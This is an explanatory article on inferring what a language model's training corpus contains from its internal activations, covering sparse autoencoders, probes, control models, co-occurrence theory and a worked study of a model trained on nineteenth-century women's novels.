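# Studying a language model's training data through its internal activations

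## What it means to study a corpus through a model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a body of text called its training corpus. People have practical reasons for wanting to know what these corpora contain. For example, if a model keeps associating certain jobs with men, the association probably comes from its training text, and the remedy may involve that text too. But reading the text is rarely an option. *GPT and Prejudice* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025) describes corpora that mix web pages, books, computer code and users' posts, and that are too large to audit by hand. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes that developers increasingly keep the contents to themselves, so outsiders often can't read them at all.

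Mahran and Simbeck propose getting around this problem by using the model itself "as a lens onto the data it was trained on". Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit the corpus, so subjects that recur in the corpus should leave some trace in those numbers. An analyst who could decode them would learn about the corpus without reading it. However, a theme found this way may have come from the training corpus, from the text the analyst fed in, or from the analyst's own tools and categories, and the results can look the same in all three cases.

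### From a sentence to a hidden state

A tokenizer cuts the sentence "She married for money." into five tokens: "She", "married", "for", "money" and the full stop. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector for "money" starts out the same in any sentence, but after a few layers it also depends on "She married for".

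A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. Mahran and Simbeck trained a small model on nineteenth-century novels. It has eight layers and 896 numbers in each vector, so our five tokens would produce forty hidden states, or 35,840 unlabeled numbers.

Training changes the weights used in the layers' arithmetic. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that does come next in the corpus would have received a higher probability. If "love" and "money" often follow "married for" in the corpus, the weights gradually change until the hidden state at "for" leads to a fairly high probability for both words. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When an analyst later feeds in a sentence, the corpus is no longer present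 and can influence the model only through those weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each number in a hidden state takes part in representing many unrelated things, so we can't read marriage from one number and wealth from another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) relies on two hypotheses to explain this. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. The second is that a network can represent more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

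A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to pull these overlapping directions apart. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version with a simple rule for sparsity. With h for the hidden state, it computes

z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder E scores every feature, of which there may be thousands or millions. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D holds one direction per feature. It multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by its score and adds the results to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of the original hidden state h. The vector b is a learned offset. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. Because only k features are available for each token, the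 autoencoder reconstructs hidden states well when its features match recurring patterns.

Suppose k is 2, and at the token "money" the three highest scores are 4.1 for feature 17, 3.6 for feature 902 and 1.2 for feature 45. The rule drops feature 45 and everything below it. The reconstruction is then 4.1 times the direction of feature 17, plus 3.6 times the direction of feature 902, plus b. If feature 17 responds to text about marriage and feature 902 to text about money, the analyst can summarize a previously unreadable vector in two words.

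Top-k is one of several rules for limiting which features are active. Templeton and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the features' total activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also covers autoencoders that learn a threshold for each feature and others that share a budget of active features across a batch of tokens. The survey reports one experiment on synthetic data built from 128 known features, in which a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with k at 20 but only 23.4% with k at 50.

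Large models need large autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on hidden states that GPT-4 computed over 40 billion tokens of text. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden states with their autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions fell to the level one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A theme encoded in the part of the hidden states that the reconstructions miss will not appear among the features. Which features exist also depends on the text chosen to train the autoencoder.

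### How a feature gets its label

The autoencoder produces numbered features, which analysts then name by looking at text. Templeton and colleagues ranked passages by how strongly they activated a feature and inspected the top twenty. They named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because essentially all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge. The name leaves out the other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges that activated the feature more weakly. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a language model to name features. The model receives ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and writes a label for what the activating phrases have in common.

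Mahran and Simbeck start instead with a list of concepts. They use a probing set, a collection of short texts that people have marked with these concepts, and match each feature to the concepts whose texts it responds to. This gives tidy results, but if religion is not on the list, a feature that responds to religion will be matched to another concept, such as "duty", or to none.

Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits all the activating examples, and an earlier automatic scoring method rated it highly, even though the feature does not respond to many other uses of the word. Similarly, a corpus study could label a feature "marriage" when it responds only to proposals of marriage. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about what will activate the feature, and consider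 it weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. A label is better supported if it can be used to predict the feature's behaviour on unseen text, including near misses chosen to test the label.

### Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes

An analyst who already knows which theme to look for can use a probe instead of an autoencoder. A probe is a classifier, usually a simple one, that predicts a label from a hidden state. To look for marriage, the analyst would collect sentences about marriage and sentences about other things, run them through the model, train the probe on most of the resulting hidden states and test it on the rest. A good score shows that the hidden states contain information about the theme, but not that the model uses that information to predict the next token (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

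A probe can score well on a task because the probe itself has learned it, even if the model has not. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe that succeeds is memorising words, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence of what the model has learned.

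Two other methods turn a hidden state into words. A model multiplies the hidden state from its final layer by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. The result is a ranking of single tokens, which is often unreadable for early layers. At the word "for" in our sentence, it might show nothing recognisable in the first layers and "love" and "money" in the last ones.

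In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) get fuller descriptions by copying a hidden state out of one prompt, inserting it at a placeholder in a second prompt that invites a description, and letting the model continue. When they used hidden states from the last word of "Alexander the Great", the output referred to Great Britain for the early layers, then the Great Depression, and finally the king. They caution that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the hidden state may not have contained everything in the description. They also show that using a larger model to describe a smaller model's hidden states improves the descriptions. This seems worse for studying training data, however, because the details may come from the larger model's corpus.

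### Two inputs to every hidden state

All these methods start from a hidden state, and a hidden state has two ingredients:

h = f(x; w)

Here x is the input text, w is the model's weights, and f is the computation up to the chosen layer and token. Belinkov writes the same expression without w, which is fine when studying one fixed model. A study of training data needs to show w, because the training corpus can affect the hidden state only through w or x. If the analyst takes x from the training corpus, the corpus affects the hidden state through both. Almost any model that handles English will produce hidden states that encode marriage when given sentences about marriage, so the theme may come from x alone.

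Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how far the input text x can shape what an analyst sees. They kept the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, fixed and fed it sentences from four sources. They then looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the final hidden state. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event. Those from a collection of online novels had characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of coats and cases. An analyst with only one of the four sources would have formed a clear but wrong account of the neuron.

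Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators examined sets of ten top-activating sentences for 25 neurons and agreed that there was a pattern in 20 of them, against 4 of 29 sets drawn at random. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Randomly chosen directions in the space of hidden states did as well as the neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets, which weakens the case for treating a clear pattern as a sign that the model has a dedicated detector for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to geometry. Each source occupies its own region of the space, and neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other, so the far end of any direction will hold a cluster of similar sentences. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to looking only at the top of the ranking. That criticism is fair, and looking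 further down the ranking would improve the labels, but it would not show whether training had any part in producing a well-labelled theme.

Settling that requires holding x fixed and changing the model. Suppose two models have the same design, but one was trained on novels and the other on seed catalogues. For each model, the analyst uses the same probing set to build a probe for the theme of wealth, then records the probe's score at the end of each of two input sentences. The numbers are invented.

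| | "She married for money." | "She married in June." |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on novels | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model trained on seed catalogues | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The top left cell alone doesn't show that the novels link marriage with wealth, because the catalogue model scores nearly as high on the same sentence. Seed catalogues contain little about marriage, but they list prices, and the word "money" is enough to produce a high score. The second column is more informative. "She married in June" doesn't mention wealth, yet the model trained on novels scores 0.4 higher than the other. The text is the same in both cells, so the difference comes from the models (or from the probes, which is why one would check that both probes work equally well on other sentences). Comparing along a row, 0.9 against 0.5, measures only the effect of changing the text.

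The seed-catalogue model is a control model, meaning one with different training, or none, that the analyst puts through the same procedure. Analysts need this control because a model without the relevant training can still produce positive results. Belinkov's review gives two examples. Probes extract a good deal of information from models with random weights. And in one set of experiments, a probe could predict a property from models' hidden states even though the experimenters had removed all variation in that property from the training data. Autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on models from the Pythia family, once with the trained weights and once with random ones. In many settings, the features from the random models scored about as well as those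 from the trained models on automatic tests of how easily they could be labelled. Random weights contain nothing learned from a corpus, so something else must have made those features easy to label.

How much a control rules out depends on how close it is to the model under study. Comparing against an untrained model removes what the input text and the architecture supply by themselves, but leaves everything a model would learn from any English text, such as that brides have weddings. A control trained on a different corpus removes most of that too, and the cleanest control would be trained on the same corpus minus the passages that carry the theme. Two models trained separately do not share coordinates, however, so feature 17 in one does not correspond to feature 17 in the other. The probes in the example avoid this problem because both use the same labelled texts. Another solution is finetuning,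 which means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset. The coordinates then stay roughly aligned, so researchers can subtract the original model's hidden state from the finetuned model's on the same input text.

### Three different questions about a corpus

The question "What is in the corpus?" can mean at least three things: which themes occur in it, how common they are, or which documents contain them. Evidence that answers one of these questions is often poor evidence for the others.

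The easiest question to answer is whether a theme occurs in the corpus, provided there is a control model. Even then, a positive answer is safer than a negative one. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two problems with sparse autoencoders: one concept may be split over several features, and a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one. If a "marriage" feature stays at zero on a text about a wedding, a "brides" feature may be encoding the information instead. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the corpus lacks the theme.

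Knowing how common a theme is would be much more useful, but it is harder to find out. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) maps 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. A large number of the features concern programming, "likely reflecting the training data distribution". That may well be right, but a count of features is a count of distinguishable patterns, and a page of code contains many of them. The autoencoder's training text could also have affected how many features concern programming. Counting how often a feature activates does not help either, because that measures how common the theme is in x.

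Activations have so far been most disappointing on the question about documents, where the analyst wants a probe that distinguishes texts the model saw in training from texts it did not. In a single-author preprint, Braun reviews a probe by Liu and colleagues that scored 69.8 (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation) on a set of Wikipedia texts. But the seen texts in that set were older than the unseen ones, and other researchers had found that a classifier without access to the model could also separate them well by topic and style. The probe scored only 54.0 and 51.9 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on some test questions, where the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset.

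Braun then built a stricter procedure to test whether a probe separates the two sets better than differences in the texts alone would allow. It detected nothing, even in the deliberately contaminated models. The p-value of the one result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction. He leaves open whether models carry any general signal of familiarity. His models had seen the test items only a few times, and heavy repetition might produce a stronger signal, but documents in a huge corpus ordinarily appear only once.

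### Learning from a corpus and merely reading it

Much published work uses a model's hidden states to analyse text that the model does not need to have been trained on. Jiang and colleagues call a model used this way a "reader". They use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an autoencoder of 65,536 features trained on the hidden states of one layer. They run each document through the model and record each feature's highest activation in that document. Then they compare documents, or whole collections, by their features.

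In a sample from the Pile, a public training corpus, features for questions and answers tended to appear with features for software, and features for biography with features for lists of categories. The first pairing came from discussions in the style of the programming site Stack Exchange, and the second from Wikipedia articles. Both sites are major sources of the Pile, so the pairings reflect real structure in the corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) similarly applies autoencoders to whole-document vectors to find recurring themes in a collection.

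A reader study fixes w in the formula and varies x, so its findings are about x. The analyst does not claim that training produced the theme, and so needs no control model. The reader's own training still matters in one respect, since it determines which distinctions the features can draw. All three questions about the corpus are also easier to answer, because the analyst has the documents and can count the ones in which a feature activates and read them to check whether the label was right.

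A model used to read a corpus needs the text as input, so it can't be used when the corpus is unpublished, which is the case that made studying a corpus through a model attractive in the first place. A model trained on the corpus can in principle be studied with any input, including sentences the analyst makes up. But this approach requires some assurance that training on a body of text leaves a recoverable pattern in the weights.

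## Why training text leaves a pattern in hidden states

The main reason to expect such a pattern is an idea the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. In a collection of novels, "dowry" and "inheritance" might both appear near "estate", "daughter" and "pounds". A program that only counts neighbouring words would then group the two together without any information about their meanings.

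Word2vec, a popular program from the 2010s, applies this idea by giving each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training adjusts the vectors so that the dot product is high for words that appear close together in the corpus and low for pairs drawn at random. (The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles and positive when they point in broadly the same direction.) *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that these dot products settle at a quantity that researchers had long been calculating from word counts.

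### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 mention marriage, 50 mention wealth and 20 mention both. If the two subjects were unrelated, we would expect only 5 sentences to mention both (0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000). The real number is four times as high, so

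PMI = log₂(0.02 / (0.1 × 0.05)) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Love also appears in 100 sentences, 10 of which mention marriage. We would expect 10 by chance, so the PMI of marriage and love is log₂ 1 = 0. In this corpus, marriage is associated with wealth but not with love.

Now suppose we train word2vec on the corpus, counting words in the same sentence as neighbours and drawing one random pair for every real one. "Marriage" and "wealth" come up as a real pair 20 times and as a random pair about 5 times. Word2vec treats the dot product as the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real, so the best value here is ln(20/5), or about 1.39. This is the same PMI as before, in natural logarithms instead of bits. For "marriage" and "love" the odds are 10 to 10 and the dot product is 0. With k random pairs for each real one, the general result is

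w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where w is the vector of the first word and c is the neighbour vector of the second. A larger k lowers every dot product by the same amount.

Imagine a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and the PMI in each cell. Word2vec never builds this table, but multiplying its two sets of vectors reproduces it, apart from the constant shift. This is what it means to say that the method implicitly factorises the table. In our example, the vector for "marriage" leans towards the neighbour vector for "wealth" and is at right angles to the one for "love". Words with similar rows should also end up with similar vectors, so "wealth" and "fortune" could be close together even if no sentence contains both. (Levy and Goldberg find this intuitive but knew of no formal proof.)

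The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. Two vectors of 1,000 numbers for each word contain only about 1% as many numbers as the table. With k at 1, training missed the best possible value of its objective by 31.4% with vectors of 100 numbers and by 7.4% with vectors of 1,000. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) claims to derive the factorisation without assuming long vectors, but short ones still have to approximate the table.

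### From word vectors to next-token prediction

Levy and Goldberg's proof does not cover transformers, the type of network behind most of today's language models. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) offers the closest counterpart. They build a table with a column for every context in the corpus, such as "She married for", and a row for every word in the vocabulary. A cell is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its cells. They argue that long training arranges the final hidden states and the word vectors along the main components of this table. On a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is tulip", the first component separates plants from animals and the second separates mammals from other animals.

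This table records whether a word follows a context, not how often. If "love" follows "She married for" 90 times and "money" 10 times, both cells contain a 1. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies a simpler model with fixed context vectors, where the frequencies still affect the words' scores. Training makes the score of "love" exceed that of "money" by the logarithm of their odds, which is ln 9 or about 2.2. But the gap between the scores of words that follow a context and words that never do keeps growing as long as training continues, so it comes to dominate the geometry.

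The argument assumes that training can move each context's hidden state freely, without restrictions from the layers, and that each hidden state has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. Neither is true of real language models. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis found readable groups of words when they applied the same analysis to GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on these assumptions.

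A different line of theory is about why a concept should correspond to a direction, as probes and sparse autoencoders assume. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe text by a list of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word concerns royalty, but gender remains open until the next word, "king" or "queen". They then ask under what conditions the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" will be parallel to the difference for "man" and "woman", so that a single direction represents gender.

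Training might make the vector differences between male words and their female counterparts parallel for two reasons. First, if a model has learned that the odds of male to female are the same whatever the other concepts are, the differences must be parallel, at least within part of the space. This is a strong condition for real text to meet. Second, when a context establishes that the next word is female, the male alternatives have a probability of zero. A model can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the scores of the male and female words apart. The push is in the same direction for every pair of words that differ only in gender, and after enough training it outweighs the vectors' starting positions. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem and assumes that each combination of concepts has its own token.

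In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means exactly parallel). In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, differences for the same concept aligned with one another much more than with those for other concepts, but less closely than in the simulations.

The most important finding for a study of training data limits what we can learn from directions. The simulations produced clean directions even when the relationships between concepts were random. The directions for different concepts also tended to be nearly at right angles, including those for concepts that depended on one another in the data. So a clean direction for marriage suggests that the model learned to distinguish marriage from other things, but we can't use it to determine whether the corpus linked marriage with wealth.

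This seems to conflict with the PMI result, in which linked words have similar directions. Differences in how much room a model has explain much of the conflict. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text, then reconstruct the list. When the compressed version had only 200 numbers, related words formed clear clusters. When a network can't give every word its own direction, it helps to let "December" contribute to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The clusters weakened when the compressed version had 800 numbers, but reappeared with the addition of weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

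Another, smaller test used twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions put them in opposed pairs, and networks with twelve gave each feature its own direction, so the cycle was no longer visible. The correlations in the data were the same each time. Therefore, if an analyst finds two themes at right angles, the corpus may not connect them, or the model may have enough dimensions to keep them apart.

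### Predicting a shape from word counts

Some recent work predicts the arrangement of a whole group of words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models place the months of the year in a circle. It uses a version of word2vec in which each word has a single vector and the dot product of two words' vectors approximates 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio inside the logarithm of the PMI. Marriage and wealth, with r = 4, would have a dot product of 1.2, and marriage and love would again have 0.

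Their central assumption is that, after allowing for how common each month is, the co-occurrence of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. December should go with January about as strongly as June goes with July. A table with this symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its main components, so the first two coordinates of month number m are

(a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12))

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius a. The later components are faster waves with smaller amplitudes. Similar reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years and something like a map for American states. The predictions matched vectors trained on Wikipedia and agreed well with the hidden states of large language models. However, the proofs apply only to word vectors and do not cover, for example, the effect of context. "May" is ambiguous, and when a prompt makes clear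 that it means the month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same approach to categories. They assume that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. If so, the largest differences among the vectors should separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and smaller ones should separate birds from fish or daisies from poppies. They found this pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, one of Google's smaller models. Their quantitative tests used small, regular trees of words and excluded any word that had more than one sense among the candidates, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary vocabulary.

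It is still not fully clear why counts of word pairs matter so much in a model that reads whole passages. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that attention (the operation that mixes in information from earlier positions), when averaged over a corpus, correlates strongly with how often words appear together. This suggests part of an answer, since a transformer's layers appear to mix words partly according to those counts.

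### Reasoning from the shape back to the corpus

The theory predicts the geometry from the corpus, but an analyst without access to the corpus has to use the geometry to infer what the corpus contained. This is much harder, even if the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly.

PMI is a poor guide to how common a theme is, because the formula divides out the frequencies of the individual words. Suppose a second corpus has 10,000 sentences, with 100 on marriage, 50 on wealth and 2 on both. Marriage and wealth are each ten times rarer than in the first corpus, and the combination is a hundred times rarer, but the PMI is still 2 bits. Rare words can have the highest values. In the corpus of 1,000 sentences, two words that each appear only once, in the same sentence, have a PMI of about 10 bits.

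Different corpora can also produce exactly the same table. Here are two corpora of four sentences each, showing only the words that matter:

| Sentence | First corpus | Second corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marriage, wealth | marriage, wealth, happiness |
| 2 | marriage, happiness | marriage |
| 3 | wealth, happiness | wealth |
| 4 | (none of these) | happiness |

In both corpora, each word appears twice and each pair appears once, so any method based on pair counts will produce the same vectors for both. Only the second corpus has a sentence containing all three words. A transformer learns from longer sequences, so it could pick up this difference, and it may memorise some passages. But where the geometry of its hidden states reflects pair counts, we can't infer the documents from it.

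Karkada and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They took the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and removed every entry for a pair of months. Vectors of 1,000 numbers built from the remaining entries still placed the months (excluding "May") in a circle, in the right order, and their dot products were close to the removed values. This is possible because many other words depend on the season, such as "ski", which goes with December, and "beach", which goes with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

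A theme that runs through much of the vocabulary leaves a robust trace, which helps an analyst. But an analyst who treated the dot products as a record of co-occurrence would wrongly conclude that the months often appear together, when the table used to build the vectors had no such entries. The ideal control model, trained on the same corpus without the passages that carry the theme, is also harder to build. Deleting every sentence that mentions both marriage and wealth might not remove the association if "dowry" and "heiress" still connect them.

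An association between words also doesn't show what the writers in the corpus claimed about them. "It is wise to marry for money" and "It is hardly wise to marry for money" add the same co-occurrences of "marry", "money" and "wise" to a table of word pairs. A model trained to predict the next token could capture more than such a table, because the corpus affects the probabilities it assigns to "wise" and "foolish" after "To marry for money is". But a novel in which a ridiculous character advises marrying for money might affect those probabilities in much the same way as a novel that recommends it. A feature that links marriage with wealth could therefore come from a corpus whose writers approve of marrying for money, condemn it, or disagree about it.

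A model that runs out of space drops rare material first. Word2vec's objective gives more weight to pairs that appear more often, so when its vectors have few dimensions, the errors fall mainly on infrequent pairs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks without enough space for several correlated features kept only their principal component, the main thing they had in common. A language model could similarly end up with one direction for "engagement" and "betrothal", even if the corpus used them differently. Limited training time has a similar effect. In the analysis by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, the time needed to learn a component of the table is inversely proportional to its strength, although they could prove this only with a simpler measure of error than the usual one. Their two-layer transformer had separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data,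 but learned finer distinctions, such as living in water, between the 40th and the 200th. These theories do not predict how often something has to appear before a large model learns it, so that has to be measured.

The weights also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the corpus. Next-token training has many solutions that fit the text equally well, as Thrampoulidis points out, and the training method selects among them. The random seed sets the initial weights and often the order of the text, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous ones. Some of the resulting variation is harmless. Rotating all the vectors together changes every coordinate but preserves the dot products, which is one reason separately trained models have no common coordinates. Other differences would change an analyst's conclusions, such as the clusters that appeared or disappeared depending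 on weight decay. A sparse autoencoder adds further random variation. The circle of months appears in models of very different designs, so the broadest patterns are probably unaffected by most of this variation, but there is less reason to trust a fine distinction found in a single model.

### What a model can add

Information theory puts an upper limit on the whole enterprise. Let D be the training corpus, w the model's weights, and Q anything we would like to know about the corpus. If Q can influence the weights only through D, then

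I(Q; w) ≤ I(Q; D)

where I is mutual information, the average of PMI over all possible outcomes. Training can lose information about the corpus, but it can't create any. With a finetuned model, D has to include the text used to train the original model as well. Otherwise the weights may appear to contain more than the corpus does, when the rest came from elsewhere.

The limit applies only to the amount of information. Information can be easier to extract from hidden states than from the text, because training has already done a large calculation whose result an analyst can use. Someone could work out the order of the months from millions of scattered sentences in Wikipedia, but in the vectors that order takes up two coordinates and is visible in a plot. Likewise, a simple linear probe can read historical years and the locations of cities from hidden states.

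However, some of that calculation is possible without a model. Levy and Goldberg also built word vectors directly from a table of counts and compared both kinds with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard set of word pairs, the best correlation was 0.691 for vectors from counts and 0.666 for word2vec. Word2vec was better at grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", answering 62.7% correctly, compared with 46.6% for the best method based on counts. An analyst who has the corpus may therefore do just as well by counting when studying associations between pairs of words. A model is more useful when the pattern depends on longer stretches of text, or when only the developer has access to the corpus.

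## Models trained from scratch on a known set of books

A theme found in a model's hidden states is easiest to check when anyone can read the training corpus. If a model trained on a few dozen novels seems to link marriage with wealth, we can read the novels to see whether they make that link. Mahran and Simbeck trained such a model from scratch for *GPT and Prejudice*, so a theme found in it could not have come from earlier training. It could still have come from the probing set or the autoencoder.

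### Two versions of the experiment

Mahran and Simbeck posted the first version of the paper in September 2025 and had changed most of the experiment by the November 2025 version, which they still call a draft. They trained the first model only on Jane Austen's work and the later one on the work of ten women novelists, including Austen, the three Brontë sisters, George Eliot and Elizabeth Gaskell.

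| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Jane Austen | 37 novels by ten women |
| Tokens in the corpus | 935,517 | 7.6 million |
| Layers in the model | 12 | 8 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Layers 6 and 12 | All eight layers |
| Texts in the probing set | 318 | 665 |
| Perplexity | 90.55 | 60.4 |

The later model had a perplexity of 60.4, meaning it was about as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. On authors it had not seen in training, its perplexity was 72.4. The gap is fairly small, suggesting that much of what the model learned applies to other writers too. A theme in its hidden states may therefore be typical of fiction in general and not specific to these 37 books.

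According to the project's model card, *GPT & Prejudice* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025), the books come from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books, and their writers were active between 1778 and 1880. The model has about 124 million weights, or roughly sixteen for every token in the corpus. It processes at most 256 tokens at a time, which is less than a page of a typical novel. So it could learn that proposals and sums of money tend to appear in the same passage, but it had no direct way to learn that a quarrel in the first volume leads to a wedding in the third.

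### From labelled prompts to labelled features

The later version uses eleven concepts: male, female, family, marriage, love, emotion, duty, wealth, class, society and scandal. People labeled 665 short prompts with these concepts. Mahran and Simbeck ran the prompts through the model and recorded how strongly each prompt activated each autoencoder feature. An activation filter then reduced the number of features to score.

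For each remaining feature and each concept, they calculated the difference in firing rates, where a feature "fires" if it activates on a prompt:

ΔP = P(fire | concept present) − P(fire | concept absent)

They kept only the pairs with a positive ΔP. They then gave each pair an average precision (AP), which is high when the prompts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than the prompts without it. The concept with the highest AP became the feature's primary concept, and the runner-up became its secondary concept if its score was strong enough. Finally, polarity measures how far the primary concept is ahead:

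Polarity = (AP of primary − AP of secondary) / AP of primary

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Here is the whole calculation for an invented feature and ten invented prompts. Four prompts activate the feature:

| Rank | Prompt | Activation | Marriage | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "He offered her his hand and four thousand a year." | 5.0 | yes | yes |
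| 2 | "They fixed the wedding for June." | 4.1 | yes | no |
| 3 | "Her aunt wrote every week." | 2.6 | no | no |
| 4 | "She had been engaged since the spring." | 1.8 | yes | no |

The other six prompts leave the feature at zero. One of them is about marriage and another is about wealth.

The feature fires on three of the four marriage prompts and on one of the six others, so ΔP for marriage is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. It fires on one of the two wealth prompts and on three of the eight others, so ΔP for wealth is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. Both values are positive, so both concepts stay in.

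To get the AP for marriage, we go down the ranking and stop at each marriage prompt to see what share of the prompts so far are about marriage. At ranks 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The last marriage prompt is tied with five others at zero, so we have to take in the whole list to reach it, and 4/10 of the list is about marriage. The AP is the average of these four shares:

AP for marriage = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.4) / 4 ≈ 0.79

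AP for wealth = (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60

Our feature's primary concept is marriage, its secondary concept is wealth, and its polarity is about 0.24. Mahran and Simbeck also sort features into named groups. They call a feature "dominant" if its secondary AP is at most 80% of its primary AP, and "two-strong" if the margin between them is at most 50%. Our feature is both, with a secondary AP at 76% of its primary AP and a margin of 24%. Because the published groups overlap, polarity is a better guide than the group names.

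### The map of the novels

The procedure matched 523 features to a concept, and these are called selective features. Their number rises from 4 in layer 1 to 147 in layer 7, then dips to 142 in layer 8. Female is the primary concept of 121 features, followed by marriage (80), family and society (77 each), male (74) and wealth (22). The other five concepts account for the remaining 72, including only one for scandal. The best single detector, a layer 6 feature that responds to male prompts, has an AP of 0.74 and no secondary concept.

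Mahran and Simbeck then map each layer, linking two concepts if some feature has one as its primary concept and the other as its secondary. Layer 1 has only a few links, mostly involving "female". Layer 4 has 16 of the 55 possible links, with a core of gender, family and marriage and a few links from that core to wealth, scandal and society. The core remains in layer 8, where marriage has become its main connection to society and wealth. The link between marriage and love is weak, and class and scandal remain at the edge of the map.

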